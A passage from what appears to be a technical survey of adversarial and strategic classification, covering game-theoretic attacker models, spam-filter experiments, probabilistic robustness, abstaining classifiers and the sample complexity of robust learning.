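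Adversarial risk minimisation is a special case of the bilevel problem. Let the attacker's loss be the negative of the learner's loss on the attacker's records, and confine each record to a norm ball around its original. The best responses are then the points that maximise the learner's loss, and the problem becomes

minimise over w the maximum of F(w, X) over all X in the balls

If the attacker controls all the data, this is the adversarial risk on the training sample.

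An attacker's best choice can be the learner's worst case even if their losses don't add up to zero. Suppose a filter gives a spam message probability p of being spam, the learner's loss is −log p, and the attacker's is −log(1 − p). Any fall in p helps the attacker and hurts the learner, so the change to the message that is best for the attacker is also worst for the learner. Separate objectives make a difference only if the attacker's ranking of the possible inputs isn't the exact reverse of the learner's.

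*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a homeowner who misreports the features of a house to get a higher valuation. The homeowner has a target price, and their loss is the squared difference between the valuation and that target. Suppose the house is worth £450,000 and the target is £480,000. A valuation of £600,000 would be a much larger error for the surveyor than one of £480,000, but the homeowner prefers £480,000. A worst-case model would train the surveyor against the £600,000 valuation if the homeowner could obtain it.

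### Moving only when it pays

Hardt and colleagues study people who change their own data to get a better decision, such as parents who buy books because a school uses the number of books at home to predict success. In their game, a designer called Jury publishes a classifier, and an applicant called Contestant sees it and may alter their input at a cost c(x, z).

The classifier answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject), so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. An applicant whom the classifier already accepts stays put. Anyone else moves to the cheapest accepted point if it costs less than 2, and otherwise doesn't move at all. The payoffs therefore define a perturbation set:

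U(x) = { z : c(x, z) < 2 }

Jury wants the final decision to match the applicant's original, true label. The classifier fails on an unqualified applicant if it accepts any point in U(x), as under adversarial risk. It fails on a qualified applicant only if it rejects every point in U(x), whereas under adversarial risk rejecting one point is enough. The criteria differ because qualified applicants also want to be accepted, so their moves help the classifier.

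Suppose a school's applicants have scores uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and those with 5 or more are qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point, and applicants will raise theirs by up to 2 points to get in. If the school accepts everyone with at least 5, applicants who start between 3 and 5 also get in, and 20% of its decisions are wrong. If it moves the cut-off to 7, only qualified applicants will reach it, and the errors disappear. The table compares this with the adversarial risk for an attacker who can move any score by up to 2 in either direction.

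| Cut-off | Errors when applicants respond | Adversarial risk, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 10% | 50% |

The adversarial risk gives the school no reason to prefer 7 to 5, because it also counts qualified applicants whose scores an attacker lowers, even though nobody in the strategic model wants to lower them.

The error rate does not include the costs to applicants. With a cut-off of 7, qualified applicants who start between 5 and 7 must each bear a cost of up to 2 for a decision they deserved anyway. Costs may also differ between groups, as in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), which uses scores in the SAT, an American admissions test, as an example. If each point costs one group 2 instead of 1, its members will raise their scores by at most 1 point. With a cut-off of 7, the school then wrongly rejects those of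 them who start between 5 and 6. With a cut-off of 6, it treats this group correctly but accepts unqualified members of the other group, so no single cut-off is right for both.

With many features, the designer's problem is easy for some costs and hard for others. Suppose each possible application has a fixed cost, and switching to a higher-cost one costs the applicant the difference. Anyone who can reach at least one accepted application can then also reach the accepted one with the lowest cost. The final decision therefore depends only on the cost of the applicant's original application, so the designer loses nothing by using a cut-off on cost. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries the possible cut-offs on labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors after applicants respond. It runs quickly even if the true labels follow a rule that is computationally hard to learn. But it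 only gets close to the best result possible in the game, which may be poor. If qualified and unqualified people have original applications with the same cost, no classifier can separate them once they respond.

Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best classifier is NP-hard for general costs, even when the costs behave like distances and the designer knows every true label. No efficient method therefore exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as computationally intractable.

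Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. In these 2015 experiments, their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

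The model assumes that applicants know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and lets applicants learn about the classifier from a sample of past decisions. A wrong guess can harm the designer as well as the applicants. If the true cut-off is 7 but applicants believe it is 5, those who start between 5 and 7 don't think they need to move, and the school rejects 20% of all applicants by mistake.

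### An attacker with no limit on movement

The quadratic cost of Brückner and Scheffer makes their problem solvable, but it also restricts how the attacker can behave. In 2024, Benfield and colleagues removed the cost and the assumptions of convexity and a unique best response. Their attacker generates new messages instead of editing existing ones. Each message is a list of zeros and ones that records which of the 1,000 most common words it contains, and the attacker chooses how often each word appears in a batch of messages. The method replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve so that it can use gradients.

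To solve the problem, they look for weights and word frequencies at which neither player can gain from a very small change. Any solution must meet this condition, but a point that meets it may not be the attacker's best response overall.

As shown earlier, an unlimited attacker makes adversarial risk useless. The damage is smaller here because the learner also trains on ordinary data and the attacker contributes only a small batch. Batches equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training data worked best, and batches of 20% or 25% usually did worst. The results also depended heavily on the frequencies from which the search started. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by copying these starting frequencies from real messages, which informally limits the attacker.

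### Why the limit came back

A year later, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, explained what goes wrong without a limit. They trained a classifier to tell a legitimate email about an order from a spam email warning of a compromised account. BERT, a Google language model, converted each email into a list of numbers for the classifier. They compared two replacements for the spam email, measuring how close each was to the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

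| Replacement | Cosine similarity to the original | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible rewrite with the same message | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| A string of meaningless letters | 0.735 | 0.443 |

The attacker wants a low loss, so an unrestricted one chooses the gibberish, although no reader would click on it. A requirement that the similarity be at least 0.9 rules it out. (Benfield and colleagues report that the sensible rewrite also evades the classifier. If they used natural logarithms, its loss corresponds to a 58% probability of spam, so it would get past only a filter with a cut-off above that.)

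In their new model, the attacker alters a few real records, and each altered version must have a cosine similarity of at least δ to its original. The two losses are −log p and −log(1 − p), as in the spam example above, so the attacker's best response to each record is also the learner's worst case. With these losses, the model is a form of adversarial risk minimisation on part of the training data, with a new perturbation set.

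The new set limits a record's direction but not its length, because multiplying a record by any positive number leaves its cosine similarity unchanged. If some permitted direction gets a spam message classified as legitimate, the attacker can keep lowering their loss by scaling the record up, so no best response exists. The set would need a limit on length as well.

Both papers used the same two collections: 68,338 emails from 1993 onwards, assembled for the TREC spam-filtering contests, and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. Both trained their models on the earliest 2,000 items and tested them on later ones, year by year. This is a stricter test than most, because the later spam comes from real spammers rather than the attacker the model assumes. The score, P4, is zero for a filter that marks everything as spam, while other common scores can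 reward such a filter. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression and the model of Brückner and Scheffer.

| | 2024, no limit | 2025, similarity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, against logistic regression | No better, and often worse, up to 2001; better in later years | Better in every year |
| Emails, against Brückner and Scheffer | Better from 2003 at the best batch size | Mostly better, except in 2006 |
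| Reviews, against logistic regression | No better in 2004 and 2005, better afterwards | Better in every year |
| Reviews, against Brückner and Scheffer | Worse from 2004 to 2006; level or better from 2007 at the best batch size | Better |

These comparisons make the new models look better than they would in use, because an operator has to choose the settings before the year's spam arrives. The 2024 wins mostly rely on the best of seven batch sizes in each year, and the 2025 graphs show the best classifier for each year from a search over settings. The effect was also small in the 2025 tests with 100 random starting points, where typical scores differed from logistic regression's by at most about 0.02. Some of the gain may not come from anticipating attackers, since email changes over the years for many reasons.

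The limit's clearest benefit was consistency. Over 100 random starts, the limited model's scores varied much less than the unlimited model's, so it needed fewer attempts to find a good classifier. Of the three limits tested, 0.9 gave the worst typical scores. The comparison with the unlimited model used 0.999. That limit would have excluded even the sensible rewrite in the example if its similarity were the same in the experiments, where BERT produced longer lists. The limit that works best in training may therefore be weak evidence of how far spammers really go.

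### Separate objectives inside the norm ball

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, keep the norm ball and an attacker who wants errors, but they object to having the attacker maximise the surrogate loss. The learner can safely minimise suitably scaled cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the error, but an attacker who maximises that bound may not cause an error.

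Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At A, the network gives the true class a probability of 11%, one other class 9% and the rest 10% each. At B, it gives the true class 49% and a wrong class 51%. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so ordinary adversarial training picks A, where the network still predicts the correct class.

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true one. The network errs exactly when this difference is positive for some wrong class. Their method runs one search for each wrong class, keeps the input with the largest difference, and then updates the network to lower the cross-entropy on that input. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

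As an attack, the method was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on all nine leaderboard networks, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, but it used fewer steps. As a training method, it mainly prevented the loss of robustness that often occurs late in training. Against a 40-step gradient attack, the accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training fell from 45.9% at its best point to 39.5% at the end of training, while that of a network trained with the new method fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. Both networks were far smaller than the strongest of the nine leaderboard networks, which kept 70.7% accuracy against AutoAttack.

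Robey and colleagues' claim that their formulation preserves the guarantees of surrogate losses is doubtful. With two classes, cross-entropy always rises as the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct one's, so an attacker maximising either quantity chooses the same point, and the new method is identical to ordinary adversarial training. Frank and Niles-Weed's proof that convex surrogates can fail under attack therefore still applies. Robey and colleagues left the connection to that work for future research.

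### Attackers of unknown type

All of these models assume the learner knows the attacker's objective. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) replaces the known objective with a list of possible attacker types and a probability for each, which makes the problem a Bayesian game. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if input v gets through and loses Dᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. The defender's loss from an attack equals the attacker's gain, but the defender also incurs losses from false alarms. The attacker can submit any v, so the model has no original input from which to measure distance.

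The defender may randomise, so the question is how often to flag each input. Suppose the defender wants to hold type i to an average gain of at most Gᵢ. If the defender flags v with probability π, the attacker gains (1 − π)Uᵢ(v) − πDᵢ(v) on average. Keeping this at or below Gᵢ for every type requires

π(v) ≥ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)) for every i

The defender uses the smallest probability that satisfies all these conditions, or zero if none requires flagging. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that an optimal defence always has this form. The defender then only has to find one cap Gᵢ for each type, however many features the inputs have. Lower caps reduce the damage from attacks but cause more false alarms.

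One example uses 284,807 card payments from September 2013, with the recorded frauds replaced by simulated attackers who choose the amount. A thief gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it. To cap the thief's expected gain at €70, the bank blocks a €700 payment 90% of the time, a €100 payment 30% of the time, and payments of €70 or less never. If some thieves would lose €700 when caught, blocking their €700 payments 45% of the time is enough to hold them to the same cap. But a bank that can't tell the two types apart has to block all €700 payments 90% of the time to hold both to the cap.

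The defender can learn the caps from a labelled sample without knowing how common each type is, but must know what every type on the list would gain or lose on each example. The guarantee doesn't cover types missing from the list.

Adversarial risk analysis, a related approach from Bayesian decision theory, doesn't require the two sides to share any knowledge of the game. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals, costs and beliefs, draws many random samples from them, and works out the best attack for each. The defender treats these attacks as a forecast and chooses the classifier with the lowest expected loss under it, so inaccurate probabilities can lead to a poor choice.

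### Are payoffs harder to know than radii?

Payoff models require more information than a norm ball does. The designer needs to know the attacker's gain from each answer and the cost of each change, both in the same unit. Papers often assume that this information is available. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, for instance, the cost functions are common knowledge even though they differ between groups.

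A radius can be easier to justify because it needn't describe the attacker. On Goodfellow's view, it should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, which people can check by looking at pictures. The guarantee then covers everyone who stays within the radius, whatever their motives. The school's cut-off of 7 lacks this guarantee. A rival who could secretly lower other people's scores by 2 points would get applicants with scores between 7 and 9 rejected, and the strategic error rate would not count these rejections.

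But if the radius is meant to represent how far attackers will go, choosing it means estimating their payoffs too. In the school example, the reach of 2 points is the gain from acceptance divided by the cost per point. The similarity limit of Benfield and colleagues has the same problem. They suggest estimating it from pairs of original and altered records, but say that operators are unlikely to have the earlier versions of a spam email and will probably have to search for a value that performs well.

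A rough estimate of the payoffs can still be useful. If applicants can actually raise their scores by 3 points instead of the estimated 2, the adjusted cut-off of 7 gives 10% errors and a cut-off of 5 gives 30%. If they can raise them by only half a point, the cut-off of 7 gives 15% errors and the cut-off of 5 gives 5%. The adjusted cut-off is better whenever applicants can raise their scores by more than half the estimated amount. This is consistent with the Apontador results, where the classifier did well despite errors in the assumed costs.

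Payoffs are easier to estimate in some applications than in others. A bank knows the amount of each payment and roughly what a false alarm costs. A school can find out what test preparation costs. The cost of rewriting a piece of malware is much harder to estimate, and someone who alters a photograph may find it no harder to change many pixels than a few. Even with the right payoffs, a best-response model assumes that attackers find the most profitable change, but the field evidence suggests that many settle for simple tricks that work.

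## Probability in place of the worst case, and the option to abstain

If many attackers use only simple tricks, a defender may not need a classifier that is right at every point an attacker could choose. The defender could settle for one that is right at almost all of those points, or one that can abstain and is rarely wrong when it answers.

### Right on all but a small share

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make the first proposal. They keep a perturbation set and add a probability distribution over the perturbations in it, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. Under the 0/1 loss, an input x with label y counts as a failure only if

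P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ

where δ is a random perturbation. The classifier's risk is the probability of drawing such an input. Suppose a network misclassifies 0.8% of the ball around an image. The image then fails at ρ = 0.005 and passes at ρ = 0.01, whereas under adversarial risk it fails regardless.

For other losses, a quantile replaces the supremum. This quantile is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. At ρ = 0.05, it is the 95th percentile of the loss over the ball.

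As ρ goes to 0, the quantile approaches the essential supremum, which ignores errors that have probability zero. Even ρ = 0 is therefore slightly weaker than the worst case. A classifier that errs at exactly one point in every ball has an adversarial risk of 1 but a risk of 0 when ρ = 0.

At ρ = ½ the quantile is the median loss, which can differ from the average loss even when the distribution of perturbations is symmetric. For example, if f errs on 30% of the perturbations, the average 0/1 loss is 0.3 and the median is 0. Robey and colleagues equate the two under symmetry. With two classes and Gaussian noise, ρ = ½ gives the error rate of the majority vote in randomised smoothing.

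### How little a random perturbation does

In high dimensions, even a tiny tolerance ρ makes the requirement much easier to meet. In d dimensions, a perturbation of length ε in a random direction typically shifts a linear classifier's score by about 1/√d of the worst-case shift, the most an ℓ2 attacker with radius ε can cause. For d = 1,000 this is about 3%. An input then passes at ρ = 0.01 if its margin exceeds roughly 7% of the worst-case shift, and at ρ = 0.000001 if its margin exceeds about 15%.

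In the earlier example of two bell curves with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, the split at 0 has an ordinary risk of 15.9% and an adversarial risk of 30.9%. Adding coordinates that carry no information about the label changes neither figure. With a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, the risk is 30.5% in one dimension, where the tolerance makes little difference, and 16.8% in 1,000 dimensions.

Robey and colleagues prove the general version for the best linear classifier on such data. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between its probabilistic risk and the lowest possible ordinary risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness largely disappears once the classifier may ignore rare perturbations. They also construct problems that need fewer training examples with a tolerance than without one. But the classifier in the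 example is the same throughout, so it is no more robust than before. The result also means that random perturbations in 1,000 dimensions barely test it.

### One framework for both notions

Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, cover the worst case and the probabilistic version with one device, an attack function φ. It equals 1 at inputs where the attacker can succeed against a given classifier and 0 elsewhere. For the norm ball, φ(x) = 1 when x lies within ε of the decision boundary. For the probabilistic version, φ(x) = 1 when more than a share ρ of the perturbations of x get a different answer from x itself. In both cases the risk is

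ordinary risk + P[ f(x) = y and φ(x) = 1 ]

This definition differs slightly from the original probabilistic one, which does not require f to be correct on x itself. If f gets x wrong but nearly all of x's neighbours right, the result is a success under the original definition but an error under this one.

The theory also allows other attack functions, provided they treat the two classes alike and respond sensibly when part of the + region is relabelled. For example, if the attacker can't get a − input classified as +, shrinking the + region must not make that input vulnerable.

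Morris and Murray then let ε shrink to zero, with ρ fixed. If the two labels are equally likely only along a thin boundary, the best classifiers under attack converge to the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest ordinary risk. Earlier results measured convergence by the volume of the region where the two classifiers disagree. That volume can go to zero while small islands of wrong answers survive far from the true boundary. Morris and Murray use the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region, and convergence in this sense rules such islands out. (In the probabilistic case it does so only up to sets of zero volume, which the definition can't detect.)

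Their proven rate is very slow. The distance is at most of order ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2), so in 1,000 dimensions, cutting ε from 1 to 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.7%. They expect the true distance to be proportional to ε. The theorem also assumes that best classifiers exist, which is known for the norm ball but, as of 2024, had not been proved for either probabilistic definition.

### Training on the worst few per cent

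Quantiles are awkward to minimise, because they are neither smooth nor convex. Robey and colleagues replace the quantile with the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, known in finance as the conditional value at risk:

min over α of { α + E[ max(0, loss − α) ] / ρ }

This average is never below the quantile, so lowering it also limits the quantile. The average can be much stricter. If 3% of perturbations cause an error and ρ = 0.05, the quantile of the 0/1 loss is 0, but the worst 5% have an average loss of 0.6.

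The training method alternates between the threshold α and the network:

1. For each training input, draw a number of random perturbations and compute their losses.
2. Move α towards the level that a share ρ of the losses exceed, and repeat with fresh draws.
3. Update the network to lower the average amount by which losses exceed α.

Finding α is a convex problem whatever the network, and it requires no gradients with respect to the input, so the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. At ρ = 1 the method minimises the average loss. As ρ falls, it approaches the worst case in theory, but with a finite number of draws it can account only for the worst of those draws.

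In 2022 they tested it on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The middle column gives the share of images that a network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Untouched images | Right on 99% of perturbations | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

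The probabilistic network beats the adversarially trained one by 6 points in the middle column because it was already more accurate in the first. Its answers are no more stable, since it loses 5 points between those two columns and the adversarially trained network loses 2.

### The same name for a different measure

The newest method in this line is less one-sided. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) also try to improve "probabilistic robustness", but they use an earlier definition by Webb and colleagues. That definition has no tolerance and is just the probability that a random perturbation does not cause an error.

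The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network errs on 2% of the perturbations of every input, and another errs on all perturbations of 3% of the inputs and no others. The first is better by the average measure, at 98% against 97%, but at ρ = 0.01 it fails on every input, while the second fails on only 3%.

Zhang and colleagues' theory starts from a lower bound on the average measure. When a network errs, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average cross-entropy over random perturbations is 0.069, at most 10% of them can cause an error. Zhang and colleagues write a bound of this kind in terms of the divergence between two distributions. Maximising the bound exactly would mean minimising the average loss under random noise, which is a decades-old form of data augmentation.

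The algorithm they run is closer to adversarial training. For each image, it takes 100 noisy gradient steps from a random starting image, favouring points near the original with a high loss. It then weights each example in proportion to exp(−β × loss), so high-loss examples count for less. The theory would set β to 0.42, but that would concentrate training on the easiest images, so they use 0.001. At that value, a difference of 5 in the loss changes an example's weight by only 0.5%.

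The table gives their results for a small network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average measure for random perturbations at two scales.

| Training | Untouched images | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Random, scale 0.1 | Random, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| New method | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

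The new method gains 3.6 points at the larger scale and almost nothing at the smaller one, but loses 13 points under attack. Some of the figures under noise are higher than the accuracy on untouched images, which the paper does not explain. Perhaps the test included only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. If so, the overall accuracy at scale 0.2 would be about 66% for the new method and 63% for adversarial training.

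Zhang and colleagues credit part of the gain to the weights. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowers the figure at scale 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0%. That drop is surprisingly large for weights that are nearly equal. It may be variation between training runs, since the tables show no spread over repeated runs.

### Attackers do not draw at random

For most images, the network is right on 99% of perturbations, but an attacker looks for the 1% that work. Against a gradient attack, the network's accuracy is 0.7%, slightly lower than that of a network with no defence.

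Robey and colleagues reply that a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy that worst-case training loses and the complexity it adds. Adversarial training overcompensates for these perturbations because it treats all perturbations alike. They note that researchers in control theory and the analysis of algorithms have long accepted guarantees that hold with high probability as an alternative to worst-case ones. This is a good argument when the perturbations come from a noisy sensor or a change in the weather, but it doesn't answer the objection about attackers, who search for errors.

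A middle case is the attacker who has no gradients and tries perturbations at random. If these come from the distribution the defender assumed, each try against a passing input succeeds at most 1% of the time when ρ = 0.01. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds can still be as high as 63%, and with 1,000 tries success can be almost certain. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about a quarter of practitioners allowed outsiders more than 1,000 queries.

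Keeping an attacker's chance of success over 1,000 tries to 1% requires a ρ of about 0.00001. To confirm that for a single input with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 random draws without an error. An attacker may also draw from a different distribution, for instance by rotating the picture, and then ρ doesn't limit their chance of success.

### Refusing to answer

The second position gives up the perturbation set. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any input, however far from the training data. They judge each answer against the true label of the submitted input, which avoids the collapse that an unlimited attacker causes under the fixed-label convention. They also let the classifier abstain.

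The learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from another distribution Q, about which it assumes nothing. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. It aims for few errors on Q, meaning wrong answers inside S, and few refusals on P. The learner cannot limit refusals on Q directly, because Q may consist entirely of inputs about which the training data give no information.

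Without the unlabelled test inputs, an attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it over and over, and the error rate on Q approaches 100%. Suppose the true rule is that numbers inside some unknown interval are positive, and all the training examples happen to be negative. The interval must then lie in a gap between training examples, but the learner can't tell which one. If it abstains on inputs in every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "negative" elsewhere, it makes at most k errors. It can't know which gaps those are until it sees where the test inputs fall.

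The general algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of classifiers.

1. Choose h from the class to fit the labelled data.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with h on all the training examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
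4. Otherwise stop.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so when the algorithm stops, h differs from the true rule on at most a share ε of the test inputs that the algorithm still answers. Every round refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No round refuses a training example, so the algorithm seldom refuses fresh inputs from P. Ordinary training can carry out step 2 on an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled with h's answer, and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer.

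The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − γ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the refusal rate on P at most ε, for

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/γ) / n

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and γ = 0.01, the formula allows 10% refusals and 20% errors. Reducing these to about 1% and 2% takes 10 million examples of each kind. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them at realistic sample sizes. Some of this slow improvement is unavoidable. When Q equals P, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly in proportion to d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no method can beat √(d/n) when the two distributions differ.

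A second version of the theorem covers an attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and h, and can replace any number of test inputs. Under adversarial risk the attacker moves last, but in this setting the learner sees the whole batch of attacks before deciding what to refuse. That suits a platform that reviews uploaded images once a day, but not a car that must react immediately to a single picture.

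### The price in refusals

The refusal rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn P into Q. If attackers write 5% of the messages and the rest still follow P, the distance is at most 0.05, so refusals rise by at most 5 percentage points. The classifier still seldom refuses honest messages, however many attacks arrive with them. If P and Q don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the classifier may refuse every input from Q.

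Label noise also weakens the best possible guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of inputs under both distributions, no method can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its refusal rate on P both stay below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters in 2020. Their attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each image, with a single pixel faintly altered in each copy. These copies made up half the test set. An existing network that learns when to abstain without using the test inputs had an error rate of 77% on this set. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses those that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters. But the copies were easy to spot because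 they were nearly identical, and an attacker who knew about the defence would vary them more.

Abstaining is also different from being robust to small changes. The follow-up *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its algorithms are not robust to such changes, but may abstain on the altered examples instead of giving a wrong answer. That may be good enough for a spam filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person.

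Recent theory addresses the need for a batch. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) cites two 2026 papers, by Edelman and Goel and by Yu and Blanchard, on inputs that arrive in sequence, some of them inserted by an attacker. A third, by Patel and colleagues, is in the related field of testable learning with distribution shift. The sequential setting is closer to how most deployed classifiers work, but it is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn if the attacker chooses the entire sequence.

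## Does a wider perturbation set make robust learning harder?

A classifier that must always answer can only be robust over some chosen perturbation set. Widening that set raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk. It might also make the best classifier harder to find, so that a learner needs more training examples or computation to get equally close to it.

A learner starts with a class of candidate classifiers, such as linear rules, and a known perturbation set U(x). Its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to produce, with high probability and for any data distribution, a classifier whose adversarial risk is at most ε above the lowest in the class. Here ε is the target error, not a radius.

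Without an attacker, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and on the order of d/ε² otherwise, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is close to optimal. The obvious counterpart under attack is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on the training sample. Adversarial training is a heuristic for finding that classifier.

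### A class that defeats every in-class learner

This counterpart can fail completely. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no method can learn robustly if it must output a member of the class.

A finite version of their construction uses 300 images, all labelled +, whose balls do not overlap. For every choice of 100 images, the class contains one classifier that outputs − at a single point in each of the 100 chosen balls and + everywhere else. These − points are never the images themselves, and no two classifiers have a − point in common. Labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that output − at the first point, one for each label of the second. At most one classifier outputs − at any given point, so the VC dimension is 1.

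Suppose only 200 of the images ever occur. The classifier whose 100 bad balls belong to the other images then has an adversarial risk of zero. A learner with 100 training examples has seen at most half of the images that occur, and can't tell which unseen images do. Any classifier it picks from the class has 100 bad balls, and on average at least 50 of them belong to images that occur, so the adversarial risk averages at least 25%.

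More examples would solve this version, but for any given sample size there is a larger version for which that many examples are too few. Montasser and colleagues combine all the versions into one class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no number of examples is enough. The failure requires a very artificial class but not a wide perturbation set, since the perturbation sets are ordinary balls of a fixed radius.

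The size of a finite perturbation set can matter to in-class learners. If the attacker has at most k options for each input, a single run of the robust minimiser needs on the order of d log(k)/ε examples, up to smaller factors, according to a result that Montasser cites. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show that in-class learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k. For a malware author who can combine optional edits, going from 10 edits to 20 doubles log k.

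### Leaving the class

In the example with 300 images, a classifier that always answers + has no adversarial risk, but it isn't in the class. A learner could construct it by taking the majority vote of any three different members, since at most one of them answers − at any given point.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that some learner of this kind succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their learner runs the robust minimiser on every small subset of the training data and combines the resulting predictors by boosting, which adds voters one at a time and gives more weight to points that earlier voters got wrong.

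Their bound on the number of examples is of order d × d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For linear classifiers d* is close to d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d = 10. The method is also extremely slow, because the number of times it runs the minimiser grows like n^d for n training examples. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, that is about 10³⁰ runs.

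Two 2026 preprints remove the factor d* from the number of examples needed. In August, Montasser proved that order d/ε examples are enough when some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result in September. They also showed that order d/ε² examples are enough when no classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk. Montasser's bound for that case has extra logarithmic factors. These are the rates for learning without an attacker, and they hold for every known perturbation set, however wide.

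Both methods use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and keep the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Run the robust minimiser on the examples drawn.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a number of times of order d*, plus a term for the desired confidence. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can take place in parallel.
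5. Give each new input the answer that most of the resulting classifiers give.

To make the majority vote fail, an attacker has to find a single point in U(x) at which at least half of the classifiers are wrong. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere in U(x), but the vote is still correct if fewer than half are wrong at any one point.

### Why the vote makes few errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version has a short proof. It runs the robust minimiser on a random subset of the m training examples, keeping each with probability ½, and takes the vote over all 2^m possible subsets. Their result assumes that some classifier in the class is correct throughout U(x) for every training example. They prove that when each example is removed in turn and the vote is based on the others, the vote errs somewhere in the removed example's perturbation set for at most 60d of the m examples.

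Let q be the number of failures. For each failure, choose a point in the removed example's perturbation set where the vote is wrong, and call it the weak point.

1. Half of all subsets leave out a given example. When the vote without that example is wrong at its weak point, at least half of the classifiers from those subsets are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at that weak point.
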